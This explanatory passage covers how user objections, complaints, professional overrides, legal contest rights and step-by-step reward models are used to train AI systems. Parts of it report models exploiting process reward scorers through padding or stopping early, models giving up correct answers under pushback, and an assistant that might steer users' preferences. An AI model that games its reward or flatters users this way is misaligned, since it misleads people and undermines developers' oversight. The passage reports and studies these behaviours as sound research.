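Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of objections could improve a model. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the conversations, to rewrite the answer to meet the objection. They trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from scratch, either to the same requests without seeing the objection or to randomly chosen requests.

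Another model, GPT-4, graded the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and WildBench has longer and more complicated requests from real users. These are the scores after training on WildChat conversations:

| Training answers | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
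| From scratch, random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| From scratch, requests that led to an objection | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewritten to meet the objection | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one using answers that took account of the objection gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. The pattern was similar with LMSYS conversations, except that the objections didn't help Mistral on MT-Bench either. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, regardless of what the users had said.

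Liu and colleagues suggest that objections help only with easy tasks, or that they teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which hurts when the request is already detailed and clear. The second explanation fits the vegan pasta problem, because an answer rewritten for one user contains choices that the next user didn't ask for. A third possibility is that the grader was at fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that revisions made with feedback fix more problems than model judges' scores reflect.

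Using only whether users reacted positively or negatively was no more reliable. When Liu and colleagues trained the models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had objected to, Vicuna's WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data.

### Thanks that do not mean approval

A user who has given up on the tile problem might write, "Thanks for trying, I'll measure it myself." Most people would recognize this as a polite way of saying the answer was no use. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) examines what happens to a model when software misclassifies such replies as approval.

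Kongsilp used a very small language model as a shopping assistant in a simulated online store. Each day it attempted 30 purchases, and a simulated shopper reacted to each one. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. In some runs the judge was a second small model, which was given the shopper's request and reaction but not the purchase. This model's training had ended before the run began. The assistant started at about 13 on an exam scored from 0 to 100. When the judge was given the true outcome, the assistant reached about 62 within a week.

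Kongsilp used a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, to teach the judge to read reactions. Qwen3-32B was told to write several thousand reactions of specified kinds, including polite complaints, sarcasm and thanks for a failed effort, and then to label them. It labeled about half of the polite complaints, about half of the sarcastic remarks and 16% of the thanks as approval, even though it had written them itself, so using a larger model doesn't solve the problem.

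An early version of the judge badly damaged three of five runs, whose exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of the three, the assistant had learned from one to three conversations in which the shopper politely gave up. In one conversation, the assistant bought nothing, and the shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The judge gave this the top score, with 92% confidence. Few attempts passed the judge on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of what the assistant learned.

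Kongsilp then built a judge that ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of give-ups and polite complaints that the judge counted as success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%, but it also recognized fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The runs were learning from only about two purchases a day, but some earlier runs had learned from even fewer and held their gains for two weeks.

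A second experiment ruled out politeness as an explanation. The assistant handled customer service for an airline and a shop, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded what it had done. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, believing it had done so, when it had not. The judge read these reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Reading the customers' words more closely wouldn't help, because the customers didn't know the assistant had failed.

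All the shoppers and customers were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The judge's instructions included an example almost identical to the give-up that the earlier version had misjudged, so its low error rate on those reactions is partly due to familiar material. The assistant in the shop learned little more than how to complete a purchase. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real users, but real users' feedback should still depend on what they can check. The person who asks about the tile floor may thank the model for an answer of 600 square feet and discover the mistake only when a heating mat arrives that is far too big. Kongsilp suggests learning from such later events, including returns and cancellations, which come more slowly than replies but aren't affected by politeness.

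### Who complains, and about what

Most errors draw no complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared their counts with a set of 100 chatbot conversations from 2019, in which annotators had marked 48 errors but only 11 pieces of feedback. Even if each piece of feedback addressed a different error, users gave no feedback on 37 of the errors.

Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 10% are wrong, and users complain about 2% of the wrong answers. They also complain about roughly 0.5% of the right ones, because they misunderstood the answer, disliked its tone or were mistaken themselves. The complaints inbox would then receive 200 complaints about wrong answers and about 450 about right ones.

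| | Answers | Complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10,000 | 200 |
| Right | 90,000 | 450 |
| Total | 100,000 | 650 |

Users are four times as likely to complain about a wrong answer as about a right one, but only 200 of the 650 complaints, or 31%, concern real errors. The other 9,800 errors go unreported. If the developer reduces the model's error rate to 5% and the complaint rates stay the same, there will be 100 justified complaints and 475 unjustified ones, so the justified share will fall to 17%. This will make users seem less reasonable, although their behavior hasn't changed.

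Reading complaints is still a good use of a reviewer's time. At these rates, a reviewer finds a real error in nearly one complaint in three, compared with one in ten answers picked at random. But the errors people complain about are unlike the rest. Suppose that half of the 10,000 wrong answers are obviously wrong, like a 600-square-foot bathroom, and half are subtly wrong, like a bathroom area that ignores the grout. If users complain about 3.8% of the obvious errors and 0.2% of the subtle ones, they will send 190 complaints about obvious errors and 10 about subtle ones. A developer who set priorities by counting complaints would put 95% of the effort into half of the errors. Also checking a random sample of answers, including ones that users praised, would reveal the imbalance.

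### Telling a model that it is wrong

Many complaints go to the model itself, which then keeps or changes its answer. For *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues trained a small open model to predict the product of a chemical reaction. After each of three stages of training, they tested how it responded to pushback. They gave it 5,000 reactions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with a second message. The table gives the range across the three stages.

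| What followed the first answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral request to review it | 3–6% | 1–2% |
| A hint that there may be an issue | 8–12% | 3–4% |
| A statement that it is incorrect | 22–32% | 6% |
| A statement that an evaluator marked it incorrect | 20–30% | 5–6% |
| No message, but a completely new attempt | 25–42% | 17–18% |

When the model was told that it was wrong, it changed about a quarter of its right answers and corrected about one in sixteen of its wrong ones. Starting again from scratch corrected nearly three times as many wrong answers, but in two of the three stages it also lost at least as many right ones. The model was asked to find where its reasoning had gone wrong, but the software had already deleted the reasoning trace from the conversation and kept only the answer, so the model had no trace in which to look for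 the first error.

Whether a complaint improves matters depends on how often complaints are right. After the final stage, the model abandoned 32.3% of right answers and corrected 6.4% of wrong ones. If a share *q* of complaints are justified, the model gains more than it loses only when

6.4*q* > 32.3(1 − *q*),

which requires *q* to be above 83%. In the example above, *q* was 31%. If the chemistry model received those 650 complaints, it would correct about 13 of the 200 wrong answers and abandon about 145 of the 450 right ones.

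Unlike many real complaints, these messages contained no information the model could check, such as the fact that a square foot has 144 square inches. Aneesh and colleagues also ran this test only on a model with 8 billion parameters. They did not run it on the larger model they had trained, which had 27 billion, or on the leading commercial models. Still, the result suggests that when a complaint in a conversation log is followed by an apology and a new answer, the original answer may have been right. A developer needs to check that answer independently before recording it as wrong.

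### Professionals who override a recommendation

A professional who rejects a system's recommendation is better placed to judge it than most chatbot users are to judge a chatbot's answer. A doctor or loan officer knows the field, has seen the case and usually has to take responsibility for the decision. Many systems also prompt for a reason when a user overrides them, so they can collect a written objection at the moment someone finds the flaw.

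Hospitals have long experience of this from prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies, duplicate drugs and dangerous combinations. These warnings mostly come from fixed rules rather than a language model, but doctors still choose whether to accept or override them. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined 157,483 warnings and found that doctors had overridden 52.6% of them. The researchers judged about 53% of the overrides they reviewed to be appropriate, including 92% for allergy warnings but only 12% for warnings about patients' kidney function.

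An override does not prove that the system was wrong. Removing every warning that doctors often rejected would have been mostly right for allergy warnings but mostly wrong for kidney warnings. The doctor's reason for an override helps to show whether the warning was at fault. "The patient has taken this drug before without a reaction" identifies a fact that the software lacked, while "not relevant" could reflect anything from a clinical judgment to a lack of time. The researchers reviewed records of past prescriptions and recommended refining the warnings, but they did not test a system for sending each doctor's reason to the people who maintained the software. Without such a system, a recorded reason protects the doctor in a later dispute but does not help to improve the software.

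Programmers who use AI agents to write software also reject and correct a system's work, often many times a day. *LiveAsset* (2026) sampled 1,000 follow-up messages from coding sessions and kept the 331 that corrected the agent or clarified what the user wanted. Of these, 178 pointed out something wrong with the work, but 135 of the 178 did not state any requirement that the work should have met. Even users with technical knowledge mostly left the agent to infer the standard. *LiveAsset* proposes keeping the requirements users do state, with a link to the original message, so that the agent can apply them in later tasks. The method does not by itself inform the company that trained the model of these requirements.

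A useful override record would contain the recommendation, the information the system had, the system's version, the professional's decision and a short reason. A menu of reasons is quick to fill in and easy to count, but people in a hurry may pick the first one, and the menu won't include flaws nobody expected. A free-text box beside it would catch some of those flaws. The developer would also need to review some recommendations that professionals accepted, because those who trust the system too much will not record objections.

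### What a person must know to contest a decision

People refused a loan or a job have usually seen neither the system nor its reasons. To object to more than the outcome, they need to know that a system was involved, which facts about them it used, and how those facts led to the result. If they know which facts it used, they can spot a false premise, such as a debt that belongs to somebody else. To find an invalid inference or a missing check, they must also know how the system used those facts. They also need to know where to send an objection and who will consider it.

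Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

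The word "solely" limits this right a good deal. If a bank employee really considers a system's score along with other evidence before refusing a loan, Article 22 may not apply. But the EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. If the company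 claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

In the terms used for language models, an explanation of what the system actually did is faithful. A company that asked a language model to write a plausible justification after a refusal would probably not meet this standard. The court's suggestion about changed data also resembles the test that Yu and colleagues recommend for finding the cause of a model's answer. The company can test a claim such as "You would have been accepted if your income had been €200 higher" by running the system again with that income.

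Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, hiring and access to public benefits. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organization that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a separate right to have the decision changed.

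The original date of application was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). People probably can't depend on Article 86 before then, because it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. Someone could still argue that Article 86 applies already, because it is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties.

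### From an objection to a correction

The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, had run an automated assessment of her creditworthiness and found it insufficient. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, and in 2019 a federal court held that it had not explained enough. CK then asked the city authorities in Vienna to enforce that judgment, but they refused because they thought the company had already complied. She challenged the refusal before a Vienna court, which referred questions to the EU Court of Justice.

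More than five years after the 2019 judgment, the EU court settled what kind of explanation CK could demand, but did not decide whether the assessment was wrong. Her case shows that an objection can lead to years of legal proceedings before any correction is made.

Suppose a customer in CK's position did get a proper explanation, and it revealed an unpaid bill that belonged to someone else with the same name. Article 16 of the GDPR gives her the right to have the false information corrected. Article 19 requires the credit company to pass the correction on to those who received the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the phone company's refusal was fully automated, she can also contest it and have a person review it. She may then get her contract.

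None of this necessarily changes the system. If the software matches bills to people by name alone, the next customer with a common name will have the same problem. And if the flaw is in how the system weighs correct data, there is no false entry to correct.

The law can require an organization to fix its system, but one successful objection does not automatically trigger that requirement. Under the GDPR, organizations must take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and a data protection authority that finds a breach can order them to change how they process it. Article 20 of the AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw or disable it if the provider has reason to think it breaks the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. For systems like credit scoring, that duty also applies only from December 2027. Even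 then, a system can meet the requirements and still make mistakes, and the organization that receives the complaint is often not the one that built the system. Unless the two have arranged to share objections, a customer can win her case without the developer learning why the system got it wrong.

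## Training on step labels

Reviewers can mark thousands of solutions, but a model in training may write millions. Developers therefore use the step labels to train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step of new reasoning as a reviewer might. They can then use the scores to help choose among solutions or as rewards in further training.

### From labels to scores

The scorer's input is the problem and the solution up to the end of one step. Its output is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the step is correct. The target is the reviewer's label, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, and training adjusts the scorer to reduce a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. For a step with label *y* and score *r*, the loss is

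−*y* ln *r* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *r*).

One of the two terms is always zero. For a correct step, the loss is −ln *r*, which is small when *r* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *r* approaches 0.

Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of the tile solution 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10. The first three steps are correct and the fourth is a faulty conversion, so the losses are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.11, or 0.21 in total. If the scorer had given the fourth step 0.90, its loss alone would have been 2.30, and training would have pushed its score down sharply.

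The scorer is usually a language model. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict one extra token after each step, labeling the step positive, negative or neutral, and calculated the score from the probabilities of those tokens. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) also describes scorers that write a critique of the step before scoring it, so a reviewer can check the critique.

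Because many projects stop marking at the first error, a scorer can instead predict where that error is. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give the formula. The first error is at step *j* if every earlier step is correct and step *j* is wrong, so its probability is

*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ).

"No error" counts as one more position, and its probability is the product of all the scores.

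| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Step 2 | 0.98 × 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Step 3 | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 4 | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 | 0.81 |
| No error | 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.10 | 0.09 |

Training raises the probability of the position the reviewer marked, here step 4. The loss is −ln 0.81, or 0.21, the same as the total for the separate steps. The two methods therefore differ only if reviewers also label steps after the first error.

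### One score for a whole solution

To compare solutions, a developer needs a single number for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, which gives the estimated probability that every step is correct. The tile solution gets 0.09, while a version whose fourth step is correct and scores 0.90 gets 0.81. Using the lowest step score instead gives 0.10 and 0.90, so either method picks the right solution.

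Multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest one can rank solutions differently when the solutions differ in length. Twenty steps scored 0.97 each multiply to 0.54, while three steps scored 0.97, 0.97 and 0.60 multiply to 0.56. Multiplying therefore ranks the short solution higher despite its doubtful step, whereas the long one ranks higher by lowest score. In the experiments by Lightman and colleagues, choosing solutions by multiplying solved 78.2% of test problems and choosing by lowest score solved 77.6%, a difference of three problems in 500. The choice would matter more for long reasoning traces, because 300 steps scored 0.99 each multiply to 0.05.

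### Choosing solutions and rewarding steps

The simpler use of a scorer is to have a model solve a problem many times and keep the solution with the highest score. This works only if the model writes a correct solution at least once. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions per problem. One problem asked for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, and only 0.1% of the solutions, about two, reached the right answer of −√3. The scorer ranked a correct one first, whereas a majority vote would almost certainly have failed.

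In reinforcement learning, the scores become rewards, and the model may learn to write steps that score well without advancing the solution. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the faulty tile solution gets 3.00 and the correct one 3.80. Adding the remark "Each tile is six inches wide", scored 0.99, raises the faulty solution to 3.99, above the correct one. Using the lowest step score as the reward removes the benefit of padding, but a model that stops at "7,200 square inches" then gets 0.95, more than the 0.90 for finishing the problem correctly. Multiplying the step scores also rewards stopping early.

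Lightman and colleagues saw something similar without reinforcement learning. In the first phase of PRM800K, solutions continued from whichever step a labeler had accepted, and the solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable remarks that made very slow progress.

Models can learn to exploit a scorer even when it is trained on human labels. Gadetsky and colleagues trained one scorer on PRM800K's human labels and another on the same solutions without the labels, then used each to reward several small models, basing the reward on roughly the lowest step score. With the human-labeled scorer, a mathematical model with 7 billion parameters began exploiting the scores within 50 rounds and its training collapsed. A smaller mathematical model lasted several hundred rounds. Neither model exploited the scorer trained without labels, but a third model, which did not specialize in mathematics,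 eventually did. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems did not reliably prevent exploitation. The researchers have not fully explained the difference between the scorers, and three related models are too few to show that human labels make a scorer worse. Whether developers should reward a model's private reasoning at all is a separate dispute.

### Why the first two studies seemed to disagree

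*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first full comparison of step labels and final-answer labels. It used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators compared the model's solutions with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. The researchers counted that step and every later one as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

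They measured how often each system gave a wrong final answer and how often it reached a right answer with at least one wrong step. To measure the second, annotators checked 200 right answers from each system. In one problem, a man changes face masks twice on each of three daily outings, and the system had to work out how many masks he uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" but still reached the right answer, 12.

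| What the model learned from | How the researchers chose among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Scorer trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

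Learning from human-written solutions barely reduced wrong answers but appeared to reduce faulty reasoning considerably. The two scorers, however, performed about the same. They also gave similar results in reinforcement learning, with 12.7% wrong answers for the final-answer scorer and 12.9% for the step-label scorer. Figures for faulty steps are rough because annotators often disagreed. The 3.5% figure would be 0.5% if both annotators had to see an error and 6.5% if one was enough.

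The scorer that never saw step labels did surprisingly well. In its training data, all four steps of the tile solution would count as wrong because the answer is wrong. But 10 × 6 = 60 would also appear in many solutions that reach 50, so the scorer could learn that the multiplication is correct. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that it found recognizing a correct step easier than working out the final answer, and warn that this may not hold outside mathematics. The comparison was also uneven, because the step-label scorer started as a copy of the final-answer scorer and so had learned from both kinds of label.

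Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-4, harder problems and labels on about 75,000 solutions, nearly 50 times as many. They used the scorers only to choose among solutions and did no reinforcement learning. This time step labels clearly won. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing among 100 solutions gave the following results:

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
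|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.3% |
| Scorer trained on final answers | 63.8% |
| Scorer trained on step labels | 72.9% |

The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so the researchers ran a second experiment with small models. Their large scorer replaced the human reviewers and labeled the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. The models trained on step labels did better at every training set size. The comparison used equal numbers of solutions but did not account for the cost of labeling, which is almost nothing when a final answer is checked against a key.

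Lightman and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to scale. Their results suggest that a few step labels do about as well as many final-answer labels, as Uesato and colleagues also found, and that step labels do better once there are more of them. Difficulty probably matters too. When most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, a label that locates the error gives much more information than one that only marks the solution wrong.

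### Labels from sampled continuations

Step labels at that scale are expensive, so researchers soon looked for ways to produce them automatically. The most common method is to have a model continue the solution several times from a given step and count how many continuations reach the known correct answer. The step's "soft" label is the share that succeed, and its "hard" label is 1 if any succeeds and 0 otherwise.

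These labels measure whether the model can still reach the right answer from a step, which is different from whether the step is right. Suppose a model writes eight continuations from step 4 of the tile solution, and one corrects the conversion because 600 square feet is too large for a bathroom. The faulty step gets a hard label of 1. If a weaker model continues from step 3 and divides by 12 every time, the correct multiplication in that step gets a 0.

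*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in PRM800K. Each model's labels matched the human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. About 73% of the steps in the whole of PRM800K are correct, so if the test sample had a similar mix, labeling every step "correct" would have matched the human labels more often. Larger models did not give better labels, perhaps because they fix more of the errors in earlier steps.

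The noise also harmed the scorer. When it chose among eight solutions to each problem on four mathematics tests, its average accuracy was 71.5%. Taking the model's most likely solution gave 72.7%, and a majority vote gave 75.8%. The researchers then had a second model discard continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step under test, and replaced labels that differed strongly from the scorer's predictions. On ProcessBench, these changes raised the scorer's F1, which here combines its accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, from 30.4 to 57.4. The accuracy of its choices on the four tests rose to 75.9%, about the same as the majority vote.

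The researchers did not train on human labels here, but they needed the ones in PRM800K and ProcessBench to show that the automatic labels were poor and that the corrections helped.

### Labels from other models and planted errors

Another way to avoid paying reviewers is to ask a capable model whether each step is correct. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) did this for biology, where labels from specialists would cost too much. A typical question is whether suppressing one gene in a type of liver cell affects the activity of another. They took a majority vote among verdicts from a model judge given three different prompts and verdicts from sampled continuations. They then selected training data from 351,000 reasoning traces based on how far these sources agreed on each step and on similar steps.

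Agreement helps remove random mistakes but does not protect against shared ones. Many of the questions also have yes-or-no answers, so a continuation from a false step can reach the right answer by luck. The mathematical analysis assumes that each label's estimated reliability matches its true chance of being correct. Specialists would have to label at least a sample to test that assumption.

Gadetsky and colleagues went further, using no verdicts or known answers. They put several solutions together, marked each step with a plus or minus, and used a language model to measure how probable those marks were. They then trained a scorer to predict the most probable set. When it chose among eight solutions, average accuracy was 60.1%, against 60.0% for the same scorer trained on human labels. Eight published scorers reached between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1%,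 so this test hardly distinguishes good labels from bad ones. Finding the first error is more demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that their scorer may do this less well than the best supervised scorers.

Researchers who plant an error in a correct solution know exactly where the first mistake is. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, started with a chain of logical steps that a program had verified, changed one step, and recalculated everything after it. The result resembles the earlier tile solution that began with 10 × 6 = 50. The program also checked that the altered step didn't follow from the earlier ones. Training on pairs of original and altered chains raised the average score for choosing among eight solutions to logic problems from 0.528 to 0.591 with one model and from 0.567 to 0.615 with another.

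The method did much worse on mathematics that models wrote themselves, with an F1 of 19.2 on ProcessBench. As with the bugs planted for CriticGPT, the scorer is trained only on the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. Human reviewers can supply examples of other kinds. Zheng and colleagues describe a compromise in which automatic methods label most steps and people label only the uncertain ones. This saves money but misses steps that the automatic methods confidently mislabel.

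### Training on final answers alone

Many developers of reasoning models avoid step labels. They have the model solve problems with known answers, or write programs that software can test, and reward it for success. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey by Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), attributes much of the recent progress in mathematics and code to this approach.

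In one common version, the model solves the same problem several times, and each solution's reward is compared with the group:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts at the tile problem reach 50, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every step in a successful attempt gets +1.73, and every step in a failed one gets −0.58. This penalizes correct steps in failed attempts, but the same steps also occur in successful ones, so much of the unfair penalty cancels out over many samples.

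People still write the problems, answers and tests. People are also needed to find right answers reached by wrong reasoning, because these are rewarded as successes. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, about one in five right answers from the model trained only on final answers had a faulty step. That model is far behind current ones, so the rate may be very different now, but a final-answer check cannot measure it.

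Step scores may still improve on rewarding right answers alone. Gadetsky and colleagues compared rewards from their unlabeled scorer with rewards for right answers on three mathematics tests. With the scorer, the average test score was about four points higher for the smallest model but only one or two points higher for the larger ones. For one of the larger models, they had to use the result from before the model began exploiting the scorer.

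### Experts who grade whole proofs

Final answers are no use for a proof, where the conclusion is known in advance and the reasoning is the whole task. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned from experts' grades for whole proofs. The grades were 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error or critical gap. The researchers used these grades to train a verifier, a model that lists the problems in a proof and then grades it. If the expert's grade is *s* and the verifier's is *s′*, the basic reward is

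1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

This rewards a correct grade even if the verifier invents the flaw that justifies it. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a second checker on those grades to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, with no loss of grading accuracy. But the same checker supplied the reward and measured the quality, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

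The verifier was then used to train a model to write proofs and assess them. Of the total reward, 76% depended on the proof's grade and 24% on the accuracy of the model's self-assessment. A worthless proof could earn 0.24 if the model rated it as worthless, but nothing if the model rated it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earned 1, so the model had an incentive to find and fix mistakes before submitting.

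As the proofs improved, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts' grades with automatic ones. They ran the verifier several times on each proof, checked every reported flaw, and used the lowest grade that enough valid reports supported. A proof with no confirmed flaws in any report got a 1, and unclear cases could go to an expert or be discarded. People supplied no labels in the last two rounds of training. The researchers say the automatic grades agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks, but they don't report the rate of agreement.

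Repeated checking catches flaws that the verifier sometimes misses. If each check has an independent 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, at least one of 64 checks will find it 99.9% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the verifier lacks the knowledge to recognize the flaw.

The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. It needed a lot of computing, working on 64 candidate proofs at a time through up to 16 rounds of revision. Experts graded these final proofs, so the results are much stronger evidence than the comparisons that relied on the system's own verifier. Instead of labeling steps, people now wrote the grading standards, supplied the first grades, judged reported flaws and checked the results.

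### Do reviewers set a ceiling?

A common objection to process supervision is that it limits a model to its reviewers' level of ability. Reviewers may reject correct steps they don't understand and approve errors they can't detect. The scorer learns these mistakes, and a model trained on its scores learns to avoid those correct steps and make those errors. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chips. Software can improve a chip's layout by measuring its area and power use, even if nobody understands why the layout works, but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. Yang and colleagues add that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, people may need a model's help even to find errors.

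One reply is that reviewers can recognize good work they could not have produced. A labeler might never find the identities that simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, but can check each one. The best evidence is DeepSeekMath-V2. Its training began with human grades, and it then outscored every human contestant on the Putnam. But experts could still follow its proofs, so the result shows only that a model can outperform people at solving problems whose solutions they can judge.

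Another reply is that a model can learn the right pattern from imperfect labels. If three reviewers each judge 80% of steps correctly and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A scorer trained on many such labels could also be more accurate than any one reviewer. Chan and colleagues draw on research into this effect, which is called weak-to-strong generalization and works best when errors are scattered among correct labels. Mistakes that all the reviewers share are not scattered, and a method that uses agreement as a measure of accuracy will rate those wrong labels as especially reliable.

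Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that process supervision needs better human understanding to compete in general, and suggest helping reviewers with AI assistance, debate and training. Like AI critics, Shao and colleagues' method relies on confirming a reported flaw being easier than finding one, and it also can't catch a flaw that both the reviewer and the assistant miss.

The limit may also be partly desirable. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, the reward for that action doesn't depend on how their preferences change later. A developer might accept a less capable system in return for this protection, though the protection is weak if reviewers can't tell what an action will do.

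In mathematics, step labels appear to be limited by what reviewers can verify with time and help, which is more than they can solve. There is much less evidence for fields like biology, where an experiment may show that a conclusion everyone approved is false, but not which step was wrong.

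## Training on written comments and corrected explanations

A step label marks step 4 of the tile solution as wrong. A reviewer can also explain why in a comment, such as "Dividing by 12 converts lengths, and this is an area." A process reward model trained on labels doesn't use that comment, but other training methods do. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), arranges training methods by how much of a comment reaches the model, from those that keep the full text to those that reduce it to a number.

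### Revising the answer and training on the revision

In the simplest method, the model receives the question, its own answer and the comment, and writes several revisions. The developer picks the best one and trains the model to produce it from the question alone. In the tile floor example, the training data would be the original question followed by a solution that ends in 7,200 ÷ 144 = 50.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested this on summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. Summarizing isn't a reasoning task, but people wrote the comments and the researchers measured each stage. Hired annotators read 5,000 summaries by an OpenAI model and described the most important shortcoming of each. The model wrote five revisions of every summary, then estimated how likely each was to have taken up the comment, and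 the researchers kept the highest-rated one. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 model, to reduce

−ln π(*x*₁ | *c*),

where *c* is the post, *x*₁ is the chosen revision and π is the probability that the model gives to that revision. The comment doesn't appear in the formula. It affects training only through the revision.

That makes the quality of the revisions critical, and many of them ignored the comment. Other workers checked whether each summary dealt with the annotator's main point:

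| Summary | Dealt with the main point |
|---|---|
| Revised without seeing the comment | 30.8% |
| Revised with the comment, chosen at random | 49.6% |
| Revised with the comment, chosen by the model | 57.4% |
| Written from scratch by a person | 74.0% |

More than 40% of the chosen revisions therefore still had the flaw the annotator had pointed out. The model was also poor at choosing among revisions. People preferred its choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time.

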